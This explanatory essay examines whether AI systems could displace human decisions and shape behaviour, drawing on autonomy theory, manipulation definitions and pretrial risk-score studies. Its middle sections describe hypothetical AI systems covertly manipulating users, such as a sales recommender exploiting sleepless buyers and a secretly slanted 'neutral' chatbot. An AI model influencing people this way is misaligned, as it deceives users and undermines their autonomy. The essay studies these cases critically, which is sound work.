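# Whether AI could displace human decision-making and influence behaviour through tasks it does well

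## The argument and its parts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend treatments to doctors, estimate for judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend, choose which posts people see on social media, and answer private questions about money, illness and law. Most came into use because they did a particular task well, or at least cheaply. According to one argument, the better these systems perform, the more they will take over decisions that people used to make and influence what people believe and want, and the combined effect may be harmful even if each use was sensible. On this argument, a large enough collection of useful tools could have that effect, even if no machine had aims of its own or was more intelligent than people in general.

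It has four premises and a conclusion.

- Premise 1 (handover): Where a system does a task better than people, people and institutions tend to let it decide.
- Premise 2 (influence): Systems that select content or argue with people change what those people believe, want or do.
- Premise 3 (local benefit): Each such use, judged alone, can benefit whoever adopts it.
- Premise 4 (shared loss): The uses taken together can still reduce autonomy, skill, diversity or accountable control.
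- Conclusion: Judging AI uses one at a time is not enough, so governance must also look at their sum.

The argument depends mostly on Premises 3 and 4. If each use can pass a test of benefit while all the uses together do harm, a regulator who tests each use separately will miss the harm. Premises 1 and 2 describe how the harm could come about, and a made-up case shows that they are consistent with Premise 3. Suppose a navigation app saves each driver who follows it five minutes by way of a back street, but each driver who does so slows every other driver in town by one second as traffic backs up at the junctions. If one driver follows the app, that driver gains five minutes and nobody notices the one-second delay. If all 601 drivers in the town follow it, each gains five minutes but loses ten to delays caused by the other 600. A driver who then gives up the app loses the five minutes and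 still faces the ten-minute delay.

Because Premises 3 and 4 use the word "can", the conclusion is modest. A sound argument of this form shows that a method of assessment is incomplete, but not that the loss is happening or that it outweighs the gains. Someone could accept all four premises and still think the trade worth making. The argument also assumes that the things at risk deserve protection. Autonomy, for instance, means governing one's own life by values and reasons one would endorse on reflection, with the competence and opportunity to act on them, though philosophers have rival theories of it. Few people would call autonomy worthless, but people weigh it very differently against speed, cost or lives saved.

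### Doing, advising, deciding and shaping

"Better" in Premise 1 describes how well AI does a task, which is different from making a decision. The navigation app, for example, predicts travel times from live traffic more accurately than a driver could, and anyone can check this by timing the trips. When the app displays three routes with their times and the driver picks one, the app gives advice and the driver makes the decision. The driver may reject the fastest route because a passenger gets carsick on the bends, which is information the app doesn't have.

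A navigation app decides, in the sense used here, when its output determines which route is taken. This can happen through habit, when the driver stops looking at the alternatives and turns when told to. It can also happen by order, when a delivery firm requires its couriers to follow the app's route and penalises those who don't. The app shapes a decision when it influences a choice that the driver still makes. It might draw one route in blue and the others in grey, mark a restaurant along the way, and leave the coast road off the screen. The driver chooses freely, but from options that someone else's software selected. After a year of this, the driver may even care more about saving time and less about the view.

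Premise 1 is about AI moving from doing tasks or giving advice to making decisions, and Premise 2 is about AI shaping people's behaviour. Good performance alone does not justify letting AI make decisions. Accurate travel times can identify the fastest road, but that road is not necessarily the best one. Similarly, an accurate estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending does not settle whether to jail them.

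Advice and decision are hard to separate in practice, because a person who accepts a recommendation without thinking may act the same way as one who considers it carefully. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Asking a chatbot for background on a symptom need not count as delegation, but staying away from the hospital because the chatbot described the symptom as harmless may well count. The decision must also be consequential, which would usually exclude a commuter's choice of road but not an ambulance crew's.

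The definition is broad because it includes "framing". A patient who rejects a chatbot's recommendation, but never considers an option it left out, may still have delegated part of the decision. The definition also does not distinguish wise delegation from foolish delegation. People follow good doctors without checking, and are often right to. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reply that people who rely on a doctor or lawyer delegate only in part, can contest the advice, and have someone to hold responsible, whereas an AI system may give a single answer through opaque reasoning, with no professional liability. Their point about liability is sound. The rest of the contrast seems overdrawn, since few patients can follow a specialist's reasoning, and a user can ask a chatbot for alternatives and objections at any hour.

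Displacement goes further than delegation. It is a lasting state in which a system in effect makes decisions that people used to make, whether or not a person still signs them. An official who has forty seconds per file and sees only the recommended outcome may have formal authority over every case but no real control over the decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore ask whether the human reviewer has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the output. They treat the mere presence of a reviewer as little evidence that people still make the decisions.

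How often people delegate to AI in this sense is largely unknown. Researchers have found growing numbers of people who consult AI about health, law, financial planning and emotional troubles, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most of the studies measured intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use. Few observed anyone relying on AI in a decision with consequences. People who report using AI for health questions may still check the answers with a doctor. The authors therefore propose behavioural tests. Researchers could test whether people adopt an AI recommendation when it conflicts with their own earlier view, with expert advice or with an alternative the researchers deliberately present. They could also measure how long people spend on the options, how much they search for themselves, whether they seek a second opinion, and whether they are willing to justify the choice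 in their own words. If people who consult AI repeatedly go on deliberating as much as before, or more, that would count against the idea that consultation leads to delegation.

### What would count as evidence

Testing Premise 1 requires records of real decisions. The premise gains support if people follow a system more closely as its accuracy rises, or if institutions stop reviewing its output once it outperforms their staff. It would count against the premise if people often overrode the system's recommendations, especially where the system is clearly more accurate. Existing research already rules out any simple law, because people over-rely on automation in some settings and in others reject it after seeing it err. Motive also matters, since an agency may automate its decisions to save money rather than because the system does the task better.

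Premise 2 concerns recommendation systems and language models. A recommendation system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or products, for each user. A typical one predicts how likely the user is to click on each item, reply to it or keep watching, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. This measured activity is usually called engagement. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. An AI assistant is a product built around a language model. It holds a conversation, and current assistants can also search the web, write software and carry out multi-step tasks.

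It is much harder to show that these systems change people than to show that their users differ from non-users. Someone whose feed is full of angry political posts may have been angry already, and the software may have selected posts to match. Researchers address this problem with randomised experiments. For example, they assign some people at random to the usual feed and others to a chronological feed, then compare the groups. Because only chance decided who got which feed, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the feed. Large experiments of this kind would count against Premise 2 if they found little or no change in beliefs, wants or behaviour, or only effects that disappeared within days.

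The experiments use many different scales, such as warmth towards a political party from 0 to 100 or agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of answers in a group:

effect = (average with the system − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation of the party ratings is 20 points and a new feed raises the average by 4, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle to above about 58 per cent of those who kept the old feed. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels can mislead when a system reaches a whole country, because in a population of 100 million, a shift of only 0.02 standard deviations would move roughly 800,000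 people across the midpoint.

Premise 3 is easier to test, since the adopter usually records figures such as errors, costs, waiting times and minutes saved. Despite their concerns, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and help people who cannot afford a professional. Evidence that a use harms its adopter would count against the premise in that case. It would also make the case less relevant to the argument, because an ordinary assessment of that use alone would reveal the problem. The premise covers benefits to "whoever adopts it", so it can hold even when someone else directly loses, such as a person whose claim is turned down by an insurer's software.

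Evidence for Premise 4 must show that individual adopters gain while the group loses, for example because skills fade across a profession or decisions grow more alike. The premise would be doubtful if skill and diversity held up as adoption spread, or if the losses traced back to a few bad products. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno make a testable prediction about the sameness of decisions. They expect it to be greatest where a few companies supply the models, the models give similar advice and users have little access to other expertise, and to weaken where models differ or users keep independent ways of deciding. Randomised experiments on individuals are poorly suited to testing Premise 4 because they compare people within one society, and if users and non-users alike lose something, the two groups will look the same.

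### Where the argument comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published an early version of the worry in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that a machine can surpass its maker, as Arthur Samuel's draughts program did when it learned to beat Samuel. The speed of machines worried Wiener as much as their skill. A machine that acts faster than people can follow may do damage before anyone can object, so its makers should be sure that the purpose they build into it is the one they want. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and only carries out human intentions. This is a fair answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it doesn't answer Wiener's point about speed, because a machine can faithfully carry out a badly stated intention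 too quickly for people to stop it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to the subject after writing ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give some decisions to computers even if computers can make them. He thought the work of judges and therapists requires an understanding that comes only from living a human life. He also described how institutions kept relying on large programs that nobody understood any more, because many people had patched them over the years. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, dismissed the book as moralistic in a review.

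Weizenbaum objects to particular uses of computers, however well the computers perform. In the four-premise argument, each use may be beneficial, and the harm comes from all the uses together. A reader can therefore accept either argument and reject the other.

Both worries later became practical ones in government. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described American welfare systems in which programmers had mistranslated the eligibility rules into code, so that the software changed policy without a vote by any legislature. In 2013, Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns wrote of "algorithmic governmentality", a way of governing that acts on statistical profiles and hardly needs to address people as capable of giving reasons. The philosopher John Danaher warned of "algocracy", public decision-making that algorithms structure in ways that limit human participation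 and understanding. The more recent thesis of gradual disempowerment extends the concern to the economy and culture.

Nearly all of this work concerned narrow systems, such as a benefits calculator, a risk score or a feed. General assistants now do many such tasks. The same product may plan a journey, interpret a blood test, draft a letter to a landlord and comment on a marriage. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI, notes that by mid-2026 the best systems performed at expert level across many professional domains. It also cites census figures showing that 33 per cent of American companies with 250 or more employees used AI in January 2026 and 42 per cent in August. General assistants make the one-at-a-time method harder to apply, because a person or firm adopts the assistant once and the separate uses follow without any further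 decision that a regulator could examine. They also make a shared fault more serious, because it can now appear in medical, legal and financial advice together.

Experts take the risk seriously but rank others higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings over several rounds. The panel did not place "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers both the delegation of key decisions to AI and AI decisions that diminish human control, among the five most severe of 24 risks or among its five most common top concerns. Yet the experts' average estimate of the chance that this risk leads to catastrophe by 2030 was between 5 and 10 per cent, even if governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.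 Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

Saeri and colleagues give reasons to doubt both the probability and the ranking. Subject experts tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a proven record do, so the probability may be too high. The scale of harms may fit attacks and accidents better than gradual social change, so the ranking may be too low. In the disclosure study, Saeri and colleagues found that only 4 of the world's 100 largest listed companies, all 4 in the information sector, acknowledged the risk in public documents. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it up, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it publicly.

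## Autonomy, influence and manipulation

According to Premise 2, AI systems change what people believe, want or do. Teachers, friends and novels do the same, and few people object. Whether an influence reduces someone's autonomy depends on what autonomy requires and how the influence works, and philosophers disagree about both.

### What makes a choice one's own

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are their own. An addicted smoker is free to buy cigarettes but may disown the craving for them. The same smoker can be autonomous in the rest of life, so a loss of autonomy need not be total.

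The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this ownership with two levels of desire. A first-order desire is for a thing, such as a cigarette, and a second-order desire is about one's own desires. Smokers act on a will of their own if they wholeheartedly want their desire for a cigarette to move them, but not if they wish they could resist it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but others adopted his account as a theory of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view and later relaxed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, his revised version requires only that people be capable of asking whether they identify with a desire. Most habits meet this condition, since people could question how they take their coffee even if they never do.

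Critics asked why a second-order desire should carry more authority than the desire it judges. If it needs endorsement too, the process never ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered that endorsement can stop at "satisfaction", meaning that the person feels no restlessness about the motive or resistance to it. This stops the regress, but a hypnotist could implant a desire together with complete satisfaction with it, and the victim would pass Frankfurt's test.

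John Christman addresses the hypnotist case by looking at how a desire came about. He considers a desire authentic if the person could reflect on the process that produced it without feeling alienated from the desire, meaning judging it badly or recoiling from it. Hypnotised people would presumably recoil from their desires if they learned how they were produced. But an upbringing can shape this reaction as well as the desire, which weakens the test. Paul Benson gives the example of a successful 18-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. Benson doubts that she would have resisted this process even if she had been aware of it.

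Feminist philosophers developed relational accounts of autonomy, which start from people's dependence on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes two versions. In the causal version, parents, teachers and friends help people learn to govern themselves, and oppression can stunt that ability. In the constitutive version, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, holds that autonomous people must have actual power over the choices that direct their lives, so slaves are not autonomous, whatever they think of their situation. Andrea Westlund proposes a different social condition, answerability, which requires people to hold themselves ready to justify their commitments when others legitimately ask.

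In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) objects to the constitutive version of relational autonomy. The concept of autonomy serves partly to limit paternalism, and she argues that under real, unequal conditions the constitutive version fails to do this and supports action that reinforces oppression. The objection has force because, if subordination alone makes people non-autonomous, those most likely to be overruled lose a standard defence against paternalism.

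The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two parts. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own, not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency means that they have the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out their choices. Competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

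Authenticity, agency and competence can fail separately, as in the case of the navigation app. Drivers who have come to care only about speed, without noticing why, may have lost some authenticity. Couriers who must follow the app's route lack agency at work, and drivers who can no longer find their way without the app have lost competence. The division is useful because researchers can measure these losses in different ways. It doesn't settle what makes a motive "genuinely one's own", on which Frankfurt and Christman disagree. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI. Their scheme also leaves out answerability. Catriona Mackenzie includes it in a separate dimension of autonomy called self-authorization, as Marway (2024) explains in *How progressive are multidimensional accounts of autonomy*.

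### Persuasion, nudging, coercion and manipulation

The makers of a fitness app could encourage users to walk to work by presenting evidence about heart disease. This would be rational persuasion, because it gives people reasons they can examine and reject. They could also list the walking route above the bus, which would be a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the way choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or much altering economic incentives. An employer could threaten to dismiss anyone who takes the bus. This is coercion, which leaves workers only one sensible option, although they see the threat and reason correctly about it.

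The makers could also detect when users feel ashamed of their bodies and send the prompt at that moment, without telling them why. This would fit the definition of manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019): intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand their own decision. The weaknesses may be common to nearly everyone, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or particular to one person, such as desperation about debt. Lying is a special case of manipulation because it influences someone covertly by planting a false belief.

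Other philosophers define manipulation as any influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure too weak to count as coercion. These definitions classify open guilt trips differently. Susser and colleagues suspect that such guilt trips are attempts at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. This explanation seems too simple, since people often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. The emphasis on hiddenness is more convincing for software, because users rarely see why an item or message reached them.

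Nudges can be manipulative, but not all are. Susser and colleagues do not regard a nutrition label as manipulative, since it informs people and encourages them to think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts the healthy food at eye level, because this works through a bias that customers don't notice. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if its benefits outweigh the harm to autonomy.

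The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that data and software have made nudging much more powerful. Her example of an old-fashioned nudge is a speed hump, which never changes and slows ambulances as well as speeding drivers. Google Maps, by contrast, uses the car's position and live traffic data to work out new directions whenever a driver ignores a suggestion. A hypernudge like this adjusts the choices it offers in response to each person's behaviour and to trends among all users, and sends data back to the company that designed it. It can reach millions of people at once. Yeung bases her case on how such systems are built, not on measurements of how much they change people's behaviour.

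If manipulation means hidden influence, a hypernudge need not be manipulative. People who follow Google Maps know that it is directing them, and roughly why. Google's directions would become manipulative if the company secretly routed tired drivers past restaurants that had paid for the extra customers.

These definitions were written mainly with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it, and identifies four criteria that a definition might use.

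- Incentives: Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training. In a diagram of causes, a path runs from the system's action through the person's state of mind or behaviour to the reward.
- Intent: The system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective, and does not produce the influence by chance. This implies nothing about consciousness.
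- Covertness: People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: On one proposal, people would have been better off overall if the system had not acted as it did.

Carroll and colleagues find difficulties with all four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, because it had too little data or training. There is no agreed way to measure intent in software, but a definition without intent would count a single accident as manipulation. Covertness has no obvious threshold, since people may know that software ranks their feed without knowing how it does so or what its makers trained it to achieve. Harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and "without the feed" could mean posts in chronological order, a rival company's feed or no social media at all. Some researchers avoid this problem by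 treating all intentional influence as manipulation. On that definition, a program that chooses maths exercises to build a student's understanding would be manipulative, which is hard to accept.

### Four hard cases

Four invented cases show where the definitions disagree.

A video feed's software detects that one user skips exercise clips in the morning but watches them late at night, after looking at friends' holiday photos. It starts showing the clips at that time. The user takes up running, feels healthier and is glad of the change, but does not know that the feed influenced it. Susser and colleagues discuss a very similar case, in which a well-meaning manipulator subtly gets someone to exercise and eat better. They conclude that the person becomes healthier but is also harmed, because the source of the change is hidden. Under a definition of manipulation that requires people to end up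 worse off overall, the feed would probably not be manipulative. Under Frankfurt's theory, the desire to run would be the user's own. Under Christman's, the answer would depend on how the user would react to the truth, and it could differ between users because some would be amused and others would feel used.

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues more broadly that people can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence to show a loss of autonomy. This seems right for the running habit. Researchers could tell such users about the timing and see whether they disown the habit. Susser and colleagues have a better argument about scale. One habit of unknown origin may do little harm, but they worry about manipulation becoming a normal part of daily life.

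In another case, someone asks a chatbot how to vote in a referendum on a new tram line. The chatbot gives six arguments in favour, all true and relevant, and leaves out everything against. Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can mislead, as when someone mentions real recent crashes to keep another person off a plane. The chatbot's answer looks like rational persuasion because the voter can evaluate each argument, but the voter cannot evaluate the missing ones. How the operator presents the chatbot matters most. If it is openly the tram company's campaign assistant, the voter can allow for the bias, as jurors do with a defence lawyer. If the operator has deliberately slanted it and presents it as neutral, the selection is a hidden influence that exploits the voter's trust. Even then, the case is less clear-cut than the exercise feed, because the voter could ask for the other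 side.

The hidden-influence definition has most trouble with harm that nobody planned. Suppose a shop's software decides when to send offers and is rewarded in training for each sale. It begins sending offers at three in the morning to people who sleep badly, buy on impulse and regret it. Nobody at the shop chose this or knows about it. Susser and colleagues require intention, so on their definition the shop is not manipulating anyone, though its customers are no better off than if a salesman had planned it. A 2017 report in an Australian newspaper suggests that companies could obtain the signals such software would need. It described internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "defeated". Facebook denied ever using the information to target advertisements.

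Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers could help to identify intent in such a system by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the software adapts to keep its influence. If the customers began to sleep well but spent rashly on payday, and the offers moved to payday, the move would probably not be due to chance. The test would still not show that the software represents the customers' weakness, since it may track only sales. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for safety in any case. They also cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a human manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. By that standard, a shop that rewards sales and never checks how the software makes them could be at fault. Premise 2 is about effects on people, so it does not depend on whether anyone intended the influence.

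Someone might let an AI assistant choose their job, friends, diet and vote, never disagree with it, and be content. Nothing is hidden and nobody has made a threat, so this is neither manipulation nor coercion. It resembles Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who follows her husband's preferences in everything, tends not to form values of her own and discounts any she has. Frankfurt's theory seems to count her as autonomous because she identifies wholeheartedly with her role, and many feminist philosophers think this shows the theory is wrong. Marilyn Friedman thinks a choice of subservience can be autonomous if it reflects a person's deepest concerns, though less autonomous than rejecting it. Oshana would ask whether the person still has real power over their life. Being able to cancel the subscription may not be enough if they could no longer manage without the assistant.

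Westlund's criterion of answerability fits this case best, because it permits even extensive deference and is something observers can look for. People who defer to an assistant are still answerable for doing so if they can explain why they trust it and what would change their minds, but not if they can only repeat that it knows best.

A contented user can lose autonomy without being manipulated. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing emotionally expressive chatbots, recognises that decisions may shift from the user to the system, or that the system may shape them without the user's awareness. Researchers studying conversations with AI assistants use the broader term "situational disempowerment", which covers false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements and actions that do not fit a person's values.

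### Deference, shaped preferences and consent

A natural objection is that deference to experts, which is often wise, can be autonomous. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* goes further, arguing that people must be able to share authority over their choices with others. Both points hold for limited deference. Patients who let a surgeon choose the technique, for example, still chose the surgeon, know what they want from the operation, and can ask questions or refuse.

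The exercise feed and the shop's software fail these conditions because the people affected never knew they were handing anything over. A slanted chatbot that poses as neutral also fails them, since it makes little sense to defer to an adviser who secretly works for someone else. The reply is weaker against the person who has outsourced everything. It applies if they have no aims left by which to judge the assistant. But if they can defend the arrangement and review it from time to time, they meet much the same conditions as the patients, and the objection stands.

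Another objection is that something shapes every preference, whether parents, classmates or advertisers, so showing that software shaped one proves nothing. Susser and colleagues answer that people can usually notice such influences, reflect on them and take them into account, whereas a hidden influence prevents this. This answer works for the exercise feed, the shop's software and the chatbot falsely presented as neutral, but not for the contented user, who knows what is shaping their choices.

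The answer also exaggerates the difference between software and ordinary life, because upbringing and shop displays often influence people unnoticed too. And preferences can adapt unconsciously even when nobody hides anything. Jon Elster's example is a fox that can no longer reach some grapes and decides it never wanted them. People might likewise stop wanting whatever a recommendation system leaves out. The software differs from older influences mainly in degree, since few of them could adjust continuously to each person, as Yeung's hypernudges do.

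The third objection is that users agreed to this when they accepted the terms of service. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that deception needs specific consent, which agreeing to share data does not provide. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying it displays healthy food prominently so that more customers will choose it. The sign might make the nudge acceptable, especially if customers can eat elsewhere, but it might also make it less effective. On a social network, a notice that an algorithm serves the company's commercial success would not authorise it to steer votes. Telling users that the feed favours particular candidates might authorise this for those who read the notice and stayed, though Yeung doubts many would read it.

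Even informed people may be unable to resist a social robot's influence. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that social robots trigger instincts that knowledge does not switch off. It describes a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script suited to their cultural background. However, people react more strongly to physical robots than to characters on a screen, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

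Consent can still justify some influence if it is specific. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. Someone who had asked the feed to encourage exercise, using whatever timing worked, would have little to complain about. Approval given afterwards is weaker evidence, because the feed may have helped to produce it. A chatbot's operator can obtain real consent by stating whose interests the chatbot serves. The shop cannot obtain such consent, because it does not know what its software is doing and so has nothing to disclose.

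Friedman's view gives a reason to respect the contented user's consent, since people may value other things above their own future autonomy. But to withdraw that consent, the user would have to use judgement they have stopped exercising, so the consent may mean less each year.

Consent also tends to cover one service at a time. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Yeung cites, observes that people can hardly assess privacy risks in a series of separate transactions, because many of the harms are cumulative. The same problem would arise for autonomy if Premise 4 is true. People could make a reasonable decision about each feed and assistant without having the chance to accept or refuse their combined effect.

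## Whether better performance leads people to hand over decisions

American criminal courts offer an unusually good test of Premise 1, the claim that people tend to let a better system decide. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. The judge may also set bail, money the defendant must deposit to be released. Many judges first see a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released. The score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. Court records later show how released defendants behaved.

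Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, sort the research on these tools by whether the tool predicts how defendants will behave, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether it changes what judges decide. A tool may predict fairly well but no better than a judge, and even a tool that predicts better than every judge won't change decisions if they all disregard it. Under Premise 1, judges will tend to follow a tool when it predicts better than they do.

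### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually measure how well pretrial tools predict by the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who later missed court or committed a crime had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who did neither. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, so a typical tool ranks about two in three such pairs correctly.

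Most of these tools are much simpler than the term "AI" suggests. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, adds up points for nine factors drawn from the defendant's age and criminal history. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex methods might not help much, because the courts record only a few facts about each defendant. The records also show arrests and convictions rather than crimes, and the number of arrests depends partly on how many police officers an area has. Missed court dates are a more reliable measure.

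### An algorithm against judges

Comparing a tool with a judge is hard because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers can't assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The judge may have jailed them because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used two features of their data to deal with this. The law required the judges in their sample to consider only the risk of releasing a defendant, so jailing someone was not supposed to be a punishment. The courts also assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 80, and both see the same mix of people. Researchers can have the algorithm choose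 ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. They know how all these people behaved because a judge released them. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They measured crime mainly by missed court dates. The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent, and were most likely to make this mistake when the current charge was minor. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their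 general habits without their inconsistencies.

These gains were simulated, and no judge had to decide whether to follow the model. The research model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, whereas courts use simple points systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a more cautious reanalysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm replace the decisions where such mistakes occurred brought clear gains, but letting it replace every decision gave ambiguous results, which depended on how bad one considers jailing people compared with releasing the wrong ones.

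### What judges do with the advice

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In each of the 1,891 cases analysed, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return that requires no payment.

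*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when the judge had. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, which is slightly too low. Even the correct figure would be a poor measure of influence, because a judge and a tool will often agree without the judge seeing the tool's advice.

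Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked whether the advice reduced errors. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or by imposing bail on someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe needless bail directly, but because cases were randomly assigned, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people get one in the group with the PSA, more of them must have received needless bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The data are interim, so the final results may differ.

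They also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have imposed needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, though it was a model from 2024 or earlier. The comparison between the PSA and the judge depends on how one weighs needless bail against wrongly granted signature bonds. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly preferable if one needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongly granted signature bond. For new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The trial therefore gives little support to Premise 1, but it does not refute it either, because the judge had no good reason to hand decisions to a tool that made more mistakes.

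Judges in a large mid-Atlantic city only partly followed an algorithm's advice on whether to release or detain defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges there. At the score where the advice switched from release to detention, the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points. But the judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of all cases, releasing 54 per cent of the people it recommended detaining and detaining 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

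Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of the judges would have done better to follow the tool. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that judges who preferred to release more people would not look less accurate. The overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and nearly 70 per cent of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release. The other 10 per cent beat the tool, apparently because they made better use of information it lacked.

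This is strong evidence against Premise 1 as a general rule. The city had used some version of the tool since the mid-2000s, and it predicted better than most of the judges, but the judges still rejected more than half of its recommendations to detain.

The results from Wisconsin and the mid-Atlantic city conflict less than they seem to. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in over a third and the judge imposed it in about a quarter. A tool that strict will recommend cash bail for more harmless people even if it ranks defendants by risk quite well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. The PSA may therefore have done badly partly because of where officials had set its threshold, which is a choice about how much risk to accept.

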